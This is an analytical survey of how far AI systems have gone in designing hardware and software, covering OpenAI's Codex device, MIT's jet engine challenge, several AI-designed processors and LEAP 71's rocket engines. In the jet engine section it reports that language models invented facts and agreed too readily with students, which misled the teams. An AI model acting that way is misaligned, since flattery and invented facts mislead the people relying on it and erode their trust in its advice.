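The project in which an AI system did the widest range of work produced a device for talking to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. OpenAI announced the device on 3 November 2026. According to Diario TI, two OpenAI employees ran the side project to see whether GPT-6 Astra could design a hardware product without anyone editing its files directly. Astra wrote the functional requirements, designed the housing and its internal supports, chose the electronic components and laid out the circuit board. It also wrote the user interface, the connection to Codex, and the firmware, the software that controls the device. The design took less than a week, and a contract manufacturer produced a small batch of prototypes in less than a month.

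As Infobae's *OpenAI logra que GPT-6 y Astra diseñen un dispositivo funcional* (2026) points out, such a product normally takes separate specialists in industrial design, mechanics, electronics and programming. Writing the requirements is also more than most AI systems have done. But the employees had already decided to make a device for talking to Codex, and much of what it required followed from that choice, including a microphone and a way to reach Codex.

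The first design needed several rounds of revision before it was ready for manufacture, because Astra had not consistently allowed for the manufacturer's limits, the details of assembly, or tolerances, which are the amounts by which a part's size may differ from the drawing. Suppose a housing has exactly 20 millimetres of space for a stack of four parts, each 5 millimetres thick and accurate to within 0.1 millimetres. The stack fits on the screen, but once manufactured it can be anywhere from 19.6 to 20.4 millimetres thick, so about half of the devices won't close. An experienced engineer would leave an extra half millimetre out of habit. Comparing a design with a perfect computer model, as BenchCAD 2.0 did to detect the misplaced jaws, would not reveal this fault.

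It isn't clear how much people contributed to the revisions. OpenAI presented the project as a test without direct human edits, but Infobae reports that the company's engineers had to carry out rounds of revision to make the files manufacturable. They may have edited the files themselves, or told Astra what was wrong and let it make the changes. The second would be considerably more impressive. In either case, Astra's own checks missed problems that emerged when the design reached production.

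The device is a new combination of known parts. Smart speakers have had similar hardware for more than a decade, and OpenAI had released a small keypad for controlling its agents in July. All the information about the project comes from OpenAI, and Diario TI found no independent evaluation of the results.

OpenAI's engineering work with other companies gives the model less control. At Mazda, the model generates shapes for the front of a car, simulates the airflow and adjusts the shapes to reduce drag. Mazda's engineers then judge the shapes for style and development cost. Chip Ganassi Racing is testing the model on converting 3D scans of existing parts into editable drawings, which its engineers check. OpenAI also reports that its own hardware teams' use of its models grew 23-fold between February and October. This growth shows that the engineers find the models worth using, but it doesn't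 measure how much engineering the models do.

### A jet engine in four weeks

MIT's JARVIS Challenge provides evidence from outside the AI companies. Its products had to withstand heat and high speed, but the AI did much less of the work. MIT AeroAstro's *Can AI build a jet engine?* reports that 31 undergraduates in seven teams set out to design, build and test small jet engines in four weeks, with AI as their main engineering partner. Each engine was supposed to produce 50 to 100 pounds of thrust (about 220 to 445 newtons) and complete five one-minute runs on ordinary jet fuel. A caption in MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026) gives a more limited goal for the four weeks, which was to design the engine and to build and test a smaller version of the combustor, the part where the fuel burns. Two teams had tested complete engines by the end of May.

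The students had practically unlimited access to leading language models and used them to summarise textbooks, learn design software, compare possible engine layouts and look for suppliers. One team set up an agent as its project manager. But the students decided what to do with the advice, so the AI worked at the lowest of the three levels of involvement, doing tasks under a human plan.

Problems started in the second week, when the teams moved on to detailed design. The models invented facts, agreed too readily with the students and showed little physical understanding, which slowed the teams down and undermined their confidence in the tools. AI searches also turned up suppliers who didn't know the students and had no interest in their deadline. The suppliers who delivered were ones team members knew personally. An AI director without such relationships would have the same difficulty, at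 least until it built a reputation or could pay enough to make up for lacking one.

One of the three finalists, Fast and Fractured, relied heavily on AI to compare designs. None of its members had worked on gas turbines before. It was the only finalist whose small combustor lit on the first attempt. Suppliers then delayed the team week after week. When its complete engine ran, the rotor rubbed against the stationary housing and seized.

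A jet engine's rotor has very little clearance because air leaking past the blades wastes power. Heat and rotation expand the metal, so a gap that is correct in a cold engine can close when the engine runs. Slightly off-centre parts can also touch. MIT AeroAstro doesn't report which of these happened, or whether the cause was bad advice from an AI model, a badly made part or hurried assembly. The seizure therefore isn't evidence that the AI made a design error.

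The winning team, 811 Crew, resisted using AI throughout. Its engine started, switched to jet fuel and produced net thrust, though MIT AeroAstro doesn't say how much or whether the engine completed all five runs. The team included people who knew the design software, mechanical engineers who were good at building things, and aerospace engineers who had taken courses in gas turbine design. Andreea Bobu, one of the professors who ran the challenge, thinks the team's scepticism about AI slowed it down, which would mean the students won because of what they already knew.

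The result can't show whether AI helped or hurt, because younger students used AI more often and performance correlated strongly with year of study. A helpful tool could therefore look harmful, just as high pressure looked safe in the rocket company's records. The two teams that tested complete engines were both fairly senior, but they differed in their knowledge of turbines, and two engines are far too few for a comparison. A proper experiment would randomly assign AI use among many teams with similar experience.

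The teams also had human advisers. Zolti Spakovszky, who directs MIT's Gas Turbine Laboratory, avoided giving answers, but he might ask a team whether it knew what a rabbet fit was. A rabbet fit is a stepped joint that keeps two parts centred, so the question was a strong hint.

Hobbyists can already buy small jet engines for model aircraft, so the challenge shows more about where the time goes in a project than about whether AI can direct unprecedented work. Spakovszky concluded that manufacturing, rather than design or analysis, limited how fast the teams could work. Manufacturing apparently also limited the speed of work on OpenAI's device. If its design took a week and its prototypes a month, an instant design would have saved only about a fifth of the total time.

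### A processor from 219 words

Most of the work on a new chip happens in software, so an AI agent can do much of it without physical equipment. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe a system that their company, Verkor, built from leading language models. In 12 hours, the system turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a simple processor called VerCore. Verkor estimates that VerCore would be about as fast as a low-power Intel Celeron from 2011. The company believes that no autonomous agent had previously taken a complete processor from specification to layout.

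The document was short because it relied on extensive existing knowledge. It specified a processor that follows RISC-V, a public standard for the instructions a processor must execute, and that passes each instruction through five stages. It also set a target of at most 1.5 clock cycles per instruction on average. When the developers left out this target, the system sometimes produced a considerably slower processor. Users of such a system therefore need to know which numerical targets to specify.

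Spike, a program that simulates a correct RISC-V processor, was probably the most important help. The agent ran test programs on both Spike and VerCore and compared what they did. In one test, the third result should have gone into register 2, but VerCore put a different result into register 5. The agent traced the error to a jump in the program. VerCore had already started on the instruction after the jump and failed to discard it.

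The agent's diagnosis was good, but it could see from the comparison with Spike exactly where the two processors first differed. A processor with new instructions has no reference like Spike until someone writes one, and a mistake in that reference would carry over into the chip.

The agent made some design decisions of its own. It laid out several complete versions of the processor to compare ways of handling branches, the points where a program may jump. It chose a faster method, essentially rediscovering a feature of the original MIPS processor from the 1980s. The final clock rate was 1.48 gigahertz, short of the 1.6 specified in the document.

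The system also made mistakes that an experienced chip designer would avoid. For example, it once reasoned that part of the design would run faster because it had fewer dependent lines of code. This confuses a circuit, whose parts all work at once, with a program that runs line by line. The system corrected the error using reports from the chip-design software, but the mistake wasted time. Krishna and colleagues think that experienced human architects will have to keep guiding such systems.

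Some people in the industry objected that the models had probably seen open RISC-V designs during training. Verkor's team later called this objection specious. A customer who just wants a working processor can ignore it, but it matters a great deal when judging whether AI systems can direct projects without precedent, because textbooks explain five-stage processors in detail and students have built them for decades.

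According to a summary on the programming news site daily.dev, nobody has fabricated VerCore, and Verkor planned to demonstrate it on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be reconfigured after manufacture. The layout uses ASAP7, a research model of a 7-nanometre manufacturing process that no factory operates, so the design would need to be ported to a real process before a factory could make it.

### A computer and a program with known answers

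The American company Quilter has made a computer with 843 parts on two circuit boards, which an AI system laid out. A human supplied the schematic, which shows every part and what connects to what, and Quilter's software placed the parts and routed the copper lines between them. Quilter says that the computer started up on the first attempt, and that people spent about 38.5 hours on the work instead of an estimated 428.

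This is stronger physical evidence than a simulated processor provides, because a board with a missing connection or a short circuit often won't start. But the schematic had already specified how the computer would work and gave the software a complete list of connections to check. The system, which isn't a language model, learned by trying out layouts and scoring them against physical rules. That method suits a task with a definite goal, but it wouldn't help anyone decide what sort of computer to build.

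In a software project, an existing program can provide an even more complete answer. In July 2026, AI agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version defined correct behaviour, so when the agents weren't sure how the Rust version should handle an unusual input, they could check what the Zig version did. The port is good evidence that agents can complete a very large project. It also resembles the reconstruction tasks in Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, where Astra did much better than on other work. Anthropic owns Bun and sells coding agents, so it has a commercial interest in presenting the port as a success.

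A port can have faults that a comparison of outputs misses, such as using too much memory or failing after days of operation, but someone can still measure the old program under the same conditions.

### Chips with less precedent

*Design Conductor 2.0* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) describes Verkor's next project, VerTQ, an accelerator, which is a circuit that speeds up one kind of calculation. VerTQ runs TurboQuant, a method Google announced in March 2026 for reducing the memory that language models need while they generate text. The system had newer models and a rebuilt harness, and it took 80 hours. The developers knew of no other hardware for TurboQuant, so the agent had no known design to copy.

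The agent had Google's paper and a program that already performed the calculation. The developers also suggested where the circuit should sit, named the FPGA it should fit and set a clock rate of 125 megahertz. The agent worked out the detailed specification and the circuit's structure, which was more than it had done for VerCore. Because the existing program showed what the answer should be, the novelty was in how the circuit would compute it.

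Even that reference was less helpful than Spike. To save space, VerTQ rounds some numbers more coarsely than the program does, so small differences between the two are normal. A small difference can also be the first sign of a fault, so the agent had to investigate each one. Most turned out to be harmless rounding, but the agent also found a formula for exponentials that was much too inaccurate in some situations and replaced it with a better one. Engineers working on a new machine regularly have to decide which differences matter, because no measurement agrees perfectly with a prediction.

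The tests of the whole system were fairly limited. The largest simulated all 36 layers of a language model, but with a context of only 64 tokens (words or pieces of words). The developers say they could test 32,000 tokens with more computers. The shorter test could easily miss an error that builds up slowly over a long text. The agent laid the circuit out for a real FPGA, but the reported tests took place in simulation.

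The developers found that the agent sometimes aimed for an unrealistic clock rate, or proposed a complicated redesign when changing the software settings would do. They also found that human review had become the main bottleneck. Their only remedy was to have the human designers think through the main constraints beforehand, which helps much less when nobody knows the constraints yet.

Architect Labs, a start-up in Palo Alto, claimed in August 2026 that its AI-designed chip, Redwood, beats Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano at running a language model. The claim is based on a projection (Buntz, 2026, *Startup Architect Labs says its AI-designed chip beats NVIDIA’s Jetson Orin Nano*). Two human architects drafted the architectural specification, so they made many of the decisions about how the parts would work together. The AI system then produced the design in less than two weeks.

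Redwood does run on an FPGA, which puts it ahead of both Verkor designs. The Russian report *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ* (2026) gives the measurements. On the FPGA, a version of Redwood produced 12.1 tokens per second at 250 megahertz, while Nvidia's product produced 28 at 1,020 megahertz. Architect Labs projects 49 tokens per second for a chip made with a Samsung process. This is almost exactly what one gets by scaling the FPGA result up to Nvidia's clock rate:

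12.1 × 1,020 / 250 ≈ 49

That would be a reasonable first estimate if everything in the chip sped up equally, but a chip that runs a language model spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, and making the processor four times as fast doesn't make memory four times as fast. Architect Labs also projects that Redwood would use about half as much power as Nvidia's product. Confirming either the speed or the power use would require measuring a manufactured chip.

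Architect Labs says its tests covered 95% of the code and planned functions of its Redwood design, and that the first version it put on an FPGA showed no errors. Coverage measures how much of the design the tests exercised, so a test with a wrong expected answer still counts towards the 95%. Running without errors on the FPGA is better evidence that the design works. The Next Web's *Architect Labs raises $24M* reported in June that the company expected AI-generated designs to go to manufacturers later in the year. In September, Redwood still existed only on an FPGA, and the company was working towards production by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

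### Frostbite and the choice of an architecture

In November, Architect Labs made the much bolder claim that AI agents had designed Frostbite, a general-purpose processor with its own instruction set, from scratch (Tom's Hardware, *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims*). An ordinary processor receives its instructions in a fixed order and uses extra circuits to detect which ones could run at the same time. Frostbite's software instead turns each program into an interaction net, a graph in which each step of the computation replaces a connected pair of nodes. These pairs never overlap, so the processor can replace many at once, in any order, and still get the same result.

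The company's example is a program that places five queens on a five-by-five chessboard so that none can attack another. As an interaction net, the search consists of 3,183 small operations. The longest chain that has to run in order is 262 steps, so on average about 12 operations can run in parallel.

People chose the workloads that Frostbite should handle well and the criteria for judging it. According to Hardwareluxx's *Frostbite*, the agents then surveyed the research and compared possible architectures before developing the instruction set, the compiler (which translates programs for the processor) and the circuits together. If this account is accurate, the agents chose the architecture, one of the most important decisions in the project. Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, written after the Redwood announcement, still described defining chip architectures as work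 for human engineers.

The agents working on Frostbite first wrote a 141-page plan, but many of its figures were physically unrealistic. They then switched to a precise specification language that software can translate into Lean, a proof-checking language. Checking the design's 31 blocks took more than 800,000 lines of Lean. These proofs partly substitute for a reference processor, which VerCore had and Frostbite lacked.

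In simulation, Frostbite did 4.59 times as much work per unit of energy as a conventional processor core of similar size, averaged over 25 programs. The average was 6.02 times on the ten programs the agents had used to tune the design and 3.83 times on the other 15. Such a drop is normal when designers optimise for particular tests, and Architect Labs was right to report the two groups separately. The benefit varied widely by program, from 1.15 to 23.12 times within the second group.

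Outsiders can't repeat the comparison, which is a serious weakness, because Architect Labs says it can't name the other core for legal reasons. The core is also a fairly simple type that runs instructions in order, and comparisons with more powerful processors are still to come. The clock rate fell from 800 megahertz in an early estimate to 500 in the final layout, which shows how much a design's expected performance can change before a chip is made.

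Frostbite is still the most original of these designs. The principle behind it is decades old. Interaction nets date from 1990, and researchers at the University of Manchester were running programs as graphs of operations on a prototype computer in 1981. But the way its parts work together appears to be new, so it probably counts as a new architecture on the scale that runs from variants to new physical principles. Nobody has built any of it, so under NASA's rules it could not get past readiness level 3. Architect Labs plans to test it on an FPGA.

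In two other projects, people directed more of the work and the designs got closer to hardware. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends, directed a group of AI agents for five weeks. The work included formal proofs and ended with the submission of a chip design to a shared manufacturing run. The ideas came from that person and were partly based on a theorem from 1990. Submitting a design is an important step, but it doesn't show that the finished chip works.

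The other project, *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), started from a simple RISC-V processor. A human set the goals for each stage, suggested techniques such as running instructions out of order, approved the work and decided when to stop. The agents designed and tested the changes. The worker agents' recorded evaluations include 115 circuit simulations, 40 FPGA layouts and only four runs on a physical board. When designs are of a familiar kind, agents can evidently rely mostly on simulation to decide which ones to keep.

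### Rocket engines from written rules

Engineering can also be automated without language models. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs rocket engines with a program called Noyron, which contains rules that human engineers have worked out. The rules cover, for example, how thick a wall must be at a given pressure, how to shape the cooling channels, and what a 3D printer can make. An engineer enters the thrust, the propellants and a few other requirements, and the program calculates the complete shape of the engine.

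In June 2024, LEAP 71 fired a 3D-printed copper engine designed this way. It burned kerosene and liquid oxygen and was meant to produce 5,000 newtons of thrust, ten times as much as the chamber RocketAgent designed in simulation. The company says the design took less than two weeks and the engine worked on the first attempt. In December, the company fired an aerospike, a less common type of engine in which the exhaust flows along the outside of a central spike.

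Encoded rules have some advantages. The same requirements always produce the same engine, and engineers can trace a strange dimension back to the rule that produced it. If a test shows that a rule is wrong, they can correct it once for every later design. The rules can also include the limits of the manufacturing process, which Astra did not consistently respect in OpenAI's device.

Noyron can only apply what its engineers already understand. If a new kind of engine fails for an unfamiliar reason, people have to find the cause and write another rule. A language model can at least suggest an explanation or an architecture that nobody has encoded, as Frostbite's agents apparently did. The two methods could work well together if a language model proposed changes to the rules and engineers tested them before they affected a design. LEAP 71's engines are evidence of how far automation can go with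 good written knowledge, but not that a language model could produce that knowledge.

### The projects compared

The table applies the five criteria to the main projects. Most of the entries rely on what the companies themselves have reported.

| Project | Novelty | Who set the requirements | Who or what checked the result | Physically built | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's device | New combination of known parts | Staff chose the product and Astra wrote the requirements | OpenAI, with problems emerging in production | Yes, a small batch | Several revision rounds, with an unclear division of work |
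| JARVIS engines | Variants | MIT staff | Engine tests | Yes, one produced thrust and one seized | Students led throughout |
| VerCore | Variant | Verkor | Comparison with Spike | No | Specification beforehand, decision to stop |
| VerTQ | New circuit for a published method | Verkor set the goals and the agent wrote the details | Comparison with existing software | No | Goals and constraints beforehand |
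| Redwood | Probably a new combination | Two human architects | Company tests | On an FPGA only | None reported during design |
| Frostbite | New architecture | Staff chose the workloads and criteria | Formal proofs and company simulations | No | Not reported in detail |
| Quilter's computer | New layout of known parts | A human, through the schematic | The computer started up | Yes | About 38.5 hours |
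| Bun port | Port | The existing program | The existing program's behaviour | Not applicable | People chose the project |
| LEAP 71's first engine | Variant | Human engineers | Test firing | Yes | Engineers wrote the rules beforehand |

The lack of physical chips is partly due to manufacturing time, which is usually months. A design announced in August or November 2026 could hardly have been made and tested by the end of the year. If Redwood or Frostbite works as a physical chip in 2027, that will be much stronger evidence than anything in the table. Frostbite would be the stronger evidence of the two, because the agents apparently chose its architecture.

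Failed projects are also missing from the published record. A company can try many designs and announce only the one that worked. Krishna and colleagues say they tested their second system on many tasks and chose four to present, but they don't report how the others went. MIT did report on the whole competition. Of the seven teams that entered, one withdrew in the first week, three became finalists, two ran a complete engine, and one engine produced thrust. Companies may well succeed more often than undergraduates with a four-week deadline, but they would have to publish their failures to show it.
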